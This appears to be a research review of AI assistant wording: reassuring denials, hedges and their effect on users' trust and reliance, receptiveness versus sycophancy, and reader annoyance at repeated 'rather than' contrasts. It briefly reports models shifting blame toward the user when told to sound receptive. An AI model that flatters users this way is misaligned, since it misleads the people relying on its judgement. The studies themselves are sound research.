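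This result resembles the reasoning about "you're not broken", because the child concludes that the parent sees something to fear. *How nurses use reassurance*, a study of children's nurses, lists this as one of three explanations for the link between reassurance and distress. The others are that reassurance reinforces the child's apprehension and that it gives the child permission to show distress. But reassurance in this research includes "it's okay", which doesn't deny anything. The parent's facial expression also affected the children's ratings, and a chatbot's text has no facial expression to reveal fear or soften the words.

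People who give reassurance tend to overrate it. According to the University of Guelph's *Reassuring Parents Can Make the Shot Worse* (2010), more than 80% of parents said they often reassured their children during needle procedures, while 40% said they often used distraction. Parents who reassured were more likely to believe they had helped, but the research doesn't support that belief. A rater who imagines how a distressed user would feel and approves of "you're not broken" could make the same mistake. Researchers have to ask the people who receive the phrase whether it comforts them.

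### When a denial might help

None of these studies tested how people respond when they ask, "Is there something wrong with me?" and hear an honest "no". These users have raised the possibility of a fault themselves, so the denial doesn't reveal a hidden suspicion, and avoiding the question might suggest that the answer is yes. Weil and colleagues' argument that some corrections need an explicit denial also applies here. A user who believes they are broken could read a list of reasons why dating is hard in San Francisco and conclude that they face those problems in addition to being broken.

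Shame is another reason to answer directly. People who feel ashamed often take a bad experience as proof that something is wrong with them. "You're not broken" contradicts that belief, and "it's not just you" adds that other people have the same trouble. This benefit is plausible, but none of the medical studies above measured shame.

Some users may also be too ashamed to mention a fear that they are broken, and an assistant that waited for them to raise it would never address it. But the assistant can't tell these users apart from those who have no such fear. "A lot of people find this hard" could suit both groups, because it offers the same comfort as "you're not broken" without naming a fault.

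Kind words in general don't appear to be harmful. *Patient-centered modeling of the breast biopsy experience* compared 76 women who received standard care with 82 whose clinicians talked to them empathetically and 78 who were guided in self-hypnosis. Anxiety fell after the local anaesthetic in the empathy and self-hypnosis groups. Women who heard more negative suggestions, such as "this will hurt", tended to be more anxious, but that estimate was very uncertain.

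### Did training for sensitive conversations produce the tone?

About four months before the GPT-5.3 release, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described how the company had trained ChatGPT to respond to people in distress. It reports that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or giving advice. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

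In one sample reply, ChatGPT responds to a terrified user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It writes that no aircraft can do this, which denies the user's claim. It also writes that the feeling doesn't mean the user is "crazy", and later, "You're not in trouble. You're not being judged." The user hadn't mentioned any of those fears, though someone in that state could easily have them.

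These sentences have the same form as "you're not broken", so a model trained on many such replies might have started using the form in ordinary conversations. If so, it would mostly have reached people the clinicians hadn't designed it for. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05%, and signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%.

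No evidence connects this training to GPT-5.2's habit. OpenAI's October post covers an earlier version of GPT-5, and its March release page doesn't explain where the tone came from. The model could equally have picked up the phrase from self-help writing or from raters who liked warm replies. OpenAI could test the versions from before and after the October update on everyday questions and count the faults each one denies. An increase would support the training explanation, though other changes in the same update could also have caused it.

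### A test for reviewers

When a reply denies a fault, a reviewer can check whether the user raised that fault, directly or by clear implication, and whether the reply would still comfort the user without the denial.

| | The rest still comforts | The rest doesn't comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The user raised the fault | Keep the denial if it answers the user's question. | Keep the denial and add a reason to believe it. |
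| The user didn't raise it | Cut the denial. | Cut the denial. If the user needs comfort, offer a fact or practical help. |

GPT-5.2's San Francisco reply belongs in the bottom left cell. The user hadn't mentioned being broken, and the explanation of why dating is hard there is reassuring without the first line. The spreadsheet user belongs in the bottom right cell and only needs the formula.

An experiment on political rumours supports adding a reason to the reassurance. Nyhan and Reifler gave participants news reports hinting that a fictional state senator had resigned because of a scandal. A different explanation for his resignation cleared his name better than a denial backed by strong evidence did. Likewise, a user who writes "I feel broken" three weeks after a breakup may be more reassured by "You're not broken. Three weeks is very early, and most people still feel awful at that point"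 than by the first sentence alone.

Both questions apply only if the denial is true. If a user with chest pain asks whether something is wrong with their heart, they have raised the possibility themselves, but the assistant can't rule it out and should tell them to get medical help.

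## How hedges change trust and reliance

A user who reads "I'm not sure, but" before an answer may think less of the assistant, reject the answer, or check it before acting. These reactions need separate measures. Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by counting how often people accept an answer. Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Except for the studies of human speakers near the end, the experiments in this section used replies from AI models, often with hedges the researchers had added.

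### When a hedge improves decisions

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and users accept 90% of its unhedged answers and 40% of its hedged ones. Users decide well when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| Where the assistant hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| On all 100 answers | 28 | 18 | 46 |
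| On 30 answers, 20 of them wrong | 58 | 13 | 71 |

In the last row, users accept 75 answers, down from 90 without hedges, yet they make better decisions. Measuring only acceptance would make the assistant that never hedges look better.

Each hedge lowers the chance that a user accepts the answer by 50 percentage points. On average, this adds 0.5 good decisions when the answer is wrong and removes 0.5 when it is right. With 20 hedges on wrong answers and 10 on right ones, the net gain is (20 − 10) × 0.5, or five good decisions. In this example, hedges help if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong.

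That threshold assumes that a hedge puts users off right and wrong answers equally. In practice, a hedge may prompt users to check, and checking should mostly weed out wrong answers. A more general condition allows for this:

share of hedged answers that are wrong × drop in acceptance of wrong answers > share that are right × drop in acceptance of right answers

The threshold also holds only if acting on a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is four times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, hedging does more good than harm when more than a fifth of the hedged answers are wrong.

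### How well models aim their hedges

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured which answers models hedge without being asked. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. These hedges pass the simple test, but there were too few of them, since three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. With the acceptance rates in the example above, the hedges would improve only two or three decisions in every 100.

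Even that gain depends on how hard the questions are. The rates imply that about 44% of the answers in the study were wrong. If only 30% had been wrong and the models had hedged in the same way, they would have hedged slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the gain would have disappeared. As an assistant becomes more accurate, it has to get better at matching its hedges to its wrong answers to keep them useful.

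Models have better information about their errors than their wording conveys. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' hedging scored 0.56. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that other signals of a model's confidence typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Even at those scores, many errors still look like right answers. According to the same paper, cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers could mean withholding more than half of the right ones.

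### Hedges placed at random

An early experiment found that hedges could help even when they appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong.

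In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was correct. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
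| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the assistant is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges reliably made people less likely to agree with the assistant and less willing to use it, but more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no reliable effect on any of these. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people said the assistant was. A developer who asked only about trustworthiness would have missed that people were less willing to use the version that most improved their accuracy.

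Half of the hedged answers were wrong, so by the simple test the hedges should have made no difference. They did make a difference, perhaps because participants checked hedged answers more often. Participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the other answers in that group. The hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about eight percentage points and of right answers by only three. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and could be quite inaccurate, but if they are accurate, first-person hedges would help whenever more than about a quarter of the hedged answers were wrong.

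First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without hedging, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. On hedged answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. It lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

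People's explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the assistant's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People may therefore take "I'm not sure" as a reason to doubt the assistant in general, and "It's not clear" as a reason to doubt only that answer.

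Extra wariness helped because this assistant was wrong half the time, so often that people did best without using the assistant at all. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, extra wariness would mostly lead people to reject good answers.

### Hedges aimed at errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges that appeared only on errors, using recordings of people directing the AI model GPT-4.1 in a puzzle. Only the person could see the target pattern, and only the model could see the pieces. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" could fit more than one piece.

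The researchers showed these conversations to 210 new participants, pausing after each piece the model placed. Participants then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the model to explain or give a clearer instruction. About 36% of the moves were right, and the last column below uses that figure to calculate good decisions.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 |
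|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68 |

People who saw only the original message accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. Describing the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the model sound less confident, and well-aimed hedges reduced acceptance by another 21 points. An assistant can therefore help users catch errors by giving them something specific to check.

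The well-aimed hedges required researchers who knew the right answers, which an assistant in real use doesn't have. For a more realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. Of the 42 moves this method flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the method was hardly better than flagging moves at random.

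The general condition explains why these hedges didn't help. On flagged wrong moves, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. On flagged right moves, it fell from 87% to 49%, probably because the description had already convinced people that those moves were right, so acceptance had further to fall. With 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, the hedges prevented between four and five acceptances of wrong moves and nearly five of right ones. The larger fall is based on only 13 moves, so its exact size is uncertain.

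Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle. In a live conversation, the model would reply when asked to explain, and people might then accept some of the correct moves they had doubted.

### How much doubt readers hear

An appropriate hedge can still mislead readers if they take it to express more or less doubt than the model's confidence warrants. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People's confidence was generally a poorer guide to how often the models were right, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence scores did.

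Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. The researchers found this by selecting the ratings of matching explanations from data they had already collected. The participants had therefore not used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, and regular users of one might respond more strongly.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

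| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is too large to be chance. "I'm not sure", the most common hedge in the chat models' output, was close to the bottom of this scale.

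In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 73% of people agreed with answers that began much like the ones only 4% relied on here. The tasks might explain that difference, since the type of hedge can't. Their participants read a full answer with links and had to choose yes or no, while a trivia task can show only the opening words of a reply and let people look up the answer. Acceptance rates from one task are therefore a poor guide to rates in another, and it is more useful to compare phrases within the same task.

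Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared how much people rely on AI replies in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They did half of the questions in English. To calculate what they call overreliance risk, the researchers multiplied people's reliance on strongly worded answers by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong in a separate test.

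| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt were weak ones. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Speakers of Japanese routinely hedge more, so a hedge in Japanese is probably a weaker warning. Users of an English-language assistant that hedges everything could learn to ignore hedges in the same way.

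The risk figures apply only to strongly worded answers, so they don't give the overall risk in each language. The researchers also prompted the models to express certainty or doubt, which models seldom do unprompted. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on answers that express neither even more than on strongly worded ones. Deleting a hedge therefore makes an answer sound confident, even without a booster.

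### Stated trust and learning from mistakes

Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that displays of confidence can have small or unexpected effects. In the larger one, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They varied whether the answer was right and which indicator, if any, came with it. Some people saw no indicator or only source icons. Others saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence in the reply, such as advice to double-check because few sources agreed.

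People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 vs. 3.62 on a five-point scale). Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no reliable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect (d = 1.94).

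Confidence indicators may still be useful despite that result, because someone who already knows that an answer is wrong has no reason to consult a confidence label. Users of assistants seldom find out right away whether an answer is correct, so the small effects measured before the answer was revealed are more relevant. Those effects concern ratings of one screenshot, though, and not decisions to act.

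Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, whose interpretations included the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, and proof that the chatbot had already checked it. A user who held the last view would have little reason to check a confident answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that showing uncertainty can increase people's agreement with a model. Their 192 participants answered hard medical questions with a model's help. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each reasoning step, and others the uncertain words shaded red. Shading words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for reasoning steps made people less likely to search the internet or check the links. No format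 reliably improved accuracy.

One possible reason is that marking some words as doubtful makes the rest look safe. A verbal hedge on one sentence could have the same effect on the sentences around it. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of wrong moves that the realistic hedges had not marked rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, though the difference may be due to chance.

Feedback lets people adjust to an assistant that is too confident or too cautious. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only the percentage confidence it gave. After each judgment, participants learned whether the AI had been right.

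| The AI's stated confidence | Judged correctly, first 10 trials | Judged correctly, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched to its accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when it was wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, but 44% of those who saw reversed confidence hardly learned to use it. This suggests that an assistant that consistently hedges too much could still be useful to regular users, who would learn to read "probably" as "almost certainly". But a hedge that begins every answer would give them no pattern to learn. Users also rarely find out within seconds whether an answer was right, and may never find out.

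### Hedging by human speakers

Research on people has produced conflicting results on whether hedging damages trust. In 1978, Erickson and colleagues found that courtroom witnesses seemed less credible when they used what the researchers called powerless speech, a mix of hedges, hesitations, very polite phrases and statements that sounded like questions. Because these were combined, the experiment can't show how much the hedges contributed.

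Hedging can raise trust when a writer describes the limits of the evidence. Jensen reported in 2008 that readers of news about cancer research trusted both scientists and journalists more when the articles mentioned a study's limitations, especially when the study's own scientists pointed them out.

In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Expressing uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures slightly reduced people's trust in the numbers and their source, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Giving a numerical range reduced trust very little.

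The type of hedge explains part of the conflict. "I'm not sure" reveals a weakness in the speaker, whereas "the study followed only 40 people" and "between 3% and 5%" describe the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study of an assistant, only first-person hedges made people less willing to use it, which fits this distinction. A disavowal such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" also describes the evidence, though some readers find that phrasing annoying.

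The distinction also matters for interpreting Warren and colleagues' experiment, in which percentages received the lowest trust ratings of all the indicators and high or low labels the highest. That result may not extend to numerical ranges, because "30% confidence" rates the chatbot's own answer, while a range for unemployment gives readers the likely values of something in the world.

Marketing research by Oba and Berger, which Kim and colleagues describe, found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". This can be reconciled with Kim and colleagues' own result, since the first person could strengthen both the support for a claim expressed by "I feel like" and the doubt expressed by "I'm not sure". Oba and Berger also found "probably" more persuasive than "possibly", so the degree of doubt matters as well.

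Words such as "possible" leave the degree of doubt vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also take the word to mean a higher chance when the outcome is serious, so "possible deafness" sounds likelier than "possible insomnia". Speakers tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, but listeners tend to prefer numbers.

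The review also reports that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged falls less. An assistant that hedges might therefore score worse in a single session but better after users have found a few errors. Warren and colleagues found slight evidence of this. After people learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Some of this difference is probably because trust in the confident answers started higher.

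### Hedges as a sign of openness

A hedge can also show willingness to listen, regardless of how likely the claim is to be right. In 2020, Yeomans and colleagues introduced a measure of conversational receptiveness, meaning language that shows thoughtful engagement with a view the speaker doesn't share. They had people rate texts from disagreements and found that writers seemed more receptive when they hedged claims, emphasized agreement, acknowledged the other person's view and put things positively. Negations lower a text's receptiveness score as a sign of rejection.

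Someone who writes "That's not true" in an argument probably seems closed to the other view. But assistants also use negations to reassure, as in "You're not broken", and to give mild praise, as in "not a bad place to start". A measure that simply counted words would give lower scores to these uses too.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to language models. They had a model rate each feature and weighted the ratings to match human judgments of 2,860 texts. The scores correlated with human judgments at r = 0.48, compared with 0.34 for an existing word-based tool, so even the better measure leaves most of the variation in human judgments unexplained.

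The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, choosing cases where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. More receptive replies scored higher on common tests of social sycophancy, which measure validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing (r = 0.64). When a model rewrote the human comments to be more receptive, it kept the verdict in 98% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A developer who trained a model to do well on those tests could therefore remove polite disagreement.

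In an experiment, 200 people each compared five pairs of replies that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive version of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to it. The result held among people who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. For model-written replies, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already much more receptive than the human comments. Assistants may therefore gain little from using more receptive language.

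The rewrites changed hedges, acknowledgements and tone together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the hedges. It also measured preferences and expectations, but didn't test whether readers of the receptive version thought the verdict was less certain.

An assistant can use "may" to be polite or to express doubt. If it is sure that a user hurt a friend by reading her messages, "you may have hurt her" sounds open-minded but understates the conclusion. "I can see why you were worried, but reading her messages hurt her" acknowledges the user's view and states the conclusion clearly.

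Changing the tone can also change the verdict. Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once from the user's point of view and once in the third person. A score of 0.50 means the model assigned the same blame in both versions on average, and a higher score means it favoured the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote a reply and then rewrote it to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

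## How readers react when "not X but Y" keeps recurring

Most experiments on negation test one sentence at a time, but regular users of an assistant read the same constructions repeatedly. In the closest study of that situation, Zamaraeva and colleagues had two people read uses of "rather than" in language technology papers, some of them written by AI models, and mark the ones that annoyed them. Other experiments, on emails, press releases and social media posts, measured whether people think less of a writer they suspect of using AI.

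### How often one use annoys

The two readers, A1 and A2, had helped write the study, and both regularly review papers. A1 had five years of research experience after a doctorate and A2 had 17. They worked separately through 1,000 uses, each shown with the sentences before and after it but without its source. Their instructions were to go with their reaction and not work out the reason for it.

| Source | Uses | Annoyed A1 | Annoyed A2 | Annoyed at least one |
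|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2019 | 248 | 1.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Papers from 2026 | 652 | 11.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| 2026 papers with 35 or more uses | 100 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

Both readers found the 2026 uses more annoying, but they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. A1 marked 91 uses and A2 marked 66, with only 19 in common. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. Each reader was more consistent with themselves than with the other. When 80 uses came up again, A1 gave 76% of them the same label as before, and A2 84%.

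Only 29% of the uses that annoyed A2 also annoyed A1, so the two seem to be annoyed by different things. If A2 were simply more tolerant than A1, nearly all of those uses would have annoyed A1 too. A developer who removed everything that annoyed one tester could therefore leave in most of what annoys another.

Hiding the source may not have removed all bias. Both readers expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and a sentence's topic could reveal its date. A sentence about ChatGPT, for example, couldn't be from 2019. Another of the study's authors labelled 51 uses that the main analysis left out, and found 12 of 16 from 2019 annoying, and 17 of 26 from 2026. The low rate for 2019 in the main analysis may therefore depend on who is reading.

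### From one use to a whole paper

If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one of k uses does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The median 2026 paper has six uses, which makes that chance about 52% at A1's rate of 0.115 and about 41% at A2's rate of 0.083.

Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to the number of uses in each paper. They estimated that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy A1, 42% contain one that would annoy A2, and 63% contain one that would annoy at least one of the two, up from about 1% in 2019. Readers who disagree about single sentences can still agree that the papers have become irritating, because a paper with many uses is likely to contain at least one that bothers each reader.

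The formula assumes that every use has the same chance of annoying the reader, whatever else is in the paper. It would overstate the problem if authors who used the phrase often also used it more carefully. To check this, the researchers looked at the 22 papers with at least 35 uses. A1's rate was about the same there as elsewhere, and A2's was higher.

However, the uses that annoyed A2 were clustered in certain papers. Among them, 24 pairs came from the same paper, compared with 6.4 expected by chance. For A1, the number was 11, close to the expected 8.6. Clustering means that fewer papers are affected at the same average rate. For example, if half of all papers had a rate of 16.6% and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would still be 8.3%, but only about 33% of papers with six uses would annoy A2, rather than 41%. The estimate for A2 is therefore probably too high.

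The formula also doesn't account for irritation that builds with repetition, for which the evidence is mixed. A second "rather than" in the same excerpt made no clear difference. A1 found 9% of those uses annoying, compared with 12% of other uses, and A2 found 7% and 9% annoying. But both readers showed some signs of becoming more sensitive as they worked. A1 had the impression that this was happening, and all four of the 2019 uses that annoyed A1 came in the second of two batches. A1's rate for 2026 uses was level across the two batches but rose to 18% in a separate set labelled later. A2's rate for 2026 uses rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, then fell to 5% in the later set. Someone reading a whole paper might also react differently from someone reading scattered excerpts.

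Uses accumulate more slowly in chat. A user who sees two corrective negations a week will see six in three weeks. If each annoyed the user as often as "rather than" annoyed A1, the user would have about an even chance of being annoyed at least once in that time. Nobody has measured the real annoyance rate for chat replies.

### What the annoying uses had in common

A contrast can reject an option neutrally or disparage it. The annotation instructions gave "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations" as an example of a legitimate contrast, because it reports a real choice. But "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" praises one option and disparages the other.

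A GPT model that hadn't seen the labels measured this difference by rating, from −2 to +2, how favourably each passage presented the two options. The table compares the annoying 2026 uses with the legitimate ones.

| Feature | A1: annoying | A1: legitimate | A2: annoying | A2: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the preferred option minus rating of the rejected one | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
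| Rejected option is a position nobody holds | 34% | 18% | 55% | 19% |
| Sentence starts with "Rather than" | 15% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Subject of the main clause is "we" | 30% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Preferred option is an adjective, as in "implicit rather than explicit" | 9% | 4% | 20% | 4% |

The difference in ratings between annoying and legitimate uses is the best-supported result. It held for both readers, and a Claude model that re-rated a sample found the same pattern. The difference arises partly because about a fifth of the legitimate uses favour the rejected option, as when authors admit that a test is "diagnostic rather than a complete simulation of deployment". Without these uses, the difference shrinks to about half a point for A1 and 0.4 points for A2, but remains reliable.

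The second row concerns straw men, positions that no competent researcher would defend, such as the "universal superiority of one representation". The percentages average the judgments of two people who hadn't labelled which uses were annoying. The pattern held for both readers, A1 and A2, but A2's figure rests on only ten annoying uses. The judgments were also rough, since four coders found between 7 and 42 straw men in the same 151 uses. The instructions for A1 and A2 also used a straw man as the example of an annoying use, which may have made the two readers notice others.

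The last three rows mostly show individual taste. Sentences with "we" as the subject bothered A1, while contrasts between adjectives bothered A2.

A disavowal mentions a stronger or cruder claim to say that the writer isn't making it. In a separate set of about 400 uses, some from papers written by GPT models, disavowals annoyed both readers more often than other uses did. A1 found 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses annoying, compared with 21% and 5% for A2. In a sample from the main set, the difference was reliable only for A1.

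Disavowing a claim had almost nothing to do with disparaging it. For example, "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" doesn't criticize tested mechanisms, but it brings up a claim the reader may never have thought the writer was making. "An untested hypothesis" gives the same warning without the contrast.

Disavowals may also explain why revision can make a text more annoying. A1 was annoyed by 10% of the uses in first drafts by Claude models and by 23% of those in drafts the same models revised after a critical review. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for disavowals. Only A1 has labelled these drafts so far.

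If the same preferences hold in chat, "the bottleneck is the disk, not the processor" should annoy few people, because it presents the processor as a plausible cause. "This isn't a to-do list, it's a system for living" should annoy more, because it belittles to-do lists to promote something else. Preference scores may not reveal the problem, since open reward models tended to reward the clauses that annoyed A1.

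### An unreliable sign of machine writing

Two more of the study's authors, who didn't know its hypotheses, read 303 three-sentence passages and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. About two-thirds of the passages contained "rather than". The rest came from the same papers but contained no such contrast. The table shows the share of passages that each reader thought a model had written or had probably written.

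| Source | With "rather than" (A3, A5) | Without a contrast (A3, A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 41%, 24% | 21%, 11% |
| 2026 papers | 48%, 46% | 20%, 25% |
| Papers written by GPT models | 37%, 43% | 22%, 22% |

Both readers suspected that a machine had written a passage about twice as often when it contained the phrase, but neither could tell GPT passages from 2019 passages better than chance. Suspecting the 2019 passages was a mistake because they predate assistants like ChatGPT, and the phrase roughly doubled the rate of that mistake.

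Suspicion and annoyance were also separate reactions. Whether a paper seemed machine-written was unrelated to how much it annoyed A1 and only weakly related to how much it annoyed A2.

A phrase can become less useful as a sign of AI writing once writers start avoiding it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) describes how the word "delve" became less common after people recognized it as a sign of ChatGPT. In Mezeklieva's experiment, participants took turns editing a news article to make it seem more human. They kept finding changes to make, but the article's vocabulary became steadily less varied.

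### How suspicion affects opinions of the writer

People usually think less of a writer they know has used AI. In *LLM or Human? (2026)*, readers judged creators labelled as AI users to be less qualified and less hard-working, but trusted the quality of the text just as much. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship (2025)*, judgments became harsher as the stated share of AI writing rose. But readers of an ordinary message seldom know whether AI wrote it.

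Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared knowing that AI wrote a message with suspecting it. They asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note or a job application, and to rate the sender on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told participants different things about how they were written. Zero in the table is the average impression across all participants.

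| What participants learned | Impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| The sender wrote every word | 0.39 |
| The sender may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the whole message | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about AI judged the sender as if a human had written the whole email, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Raising the possibility that AI had written it lowered opinions of the sender, but only by about a fifth of the full penalty for an AI-written email. Zhu and Molnar calculate that this drop corresponds to believing there was a 19% chance that AI had written the email.

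Molnar told PsyPost, for *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, that academics might be "living in a bubble" when they assume that others suspect AI as readily as they do. The same caution applies to A3 and A5, who work in language technology and were looking for machine writing.

Repeating a familiar pattern such as "not X but Y" could harm a writer's reputation by reminding readers of AI. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) came closest to testing this. In three experiments, a total of 940 participants judged press releases by fictional freelancers and were told that the freelancers might have used AI. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by rewording three sentences and using rarer words. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers".

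The rewording clearly raised suspicion of AI use in two of the experiments. In the other, it did so mainly for freelancers presented as men. Participants in that experiment rated their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100 when they didn't suspect AI, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected it. That gap probably overstates the effect of suspicion, because the researchers randomised only the wording. Some participants may have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

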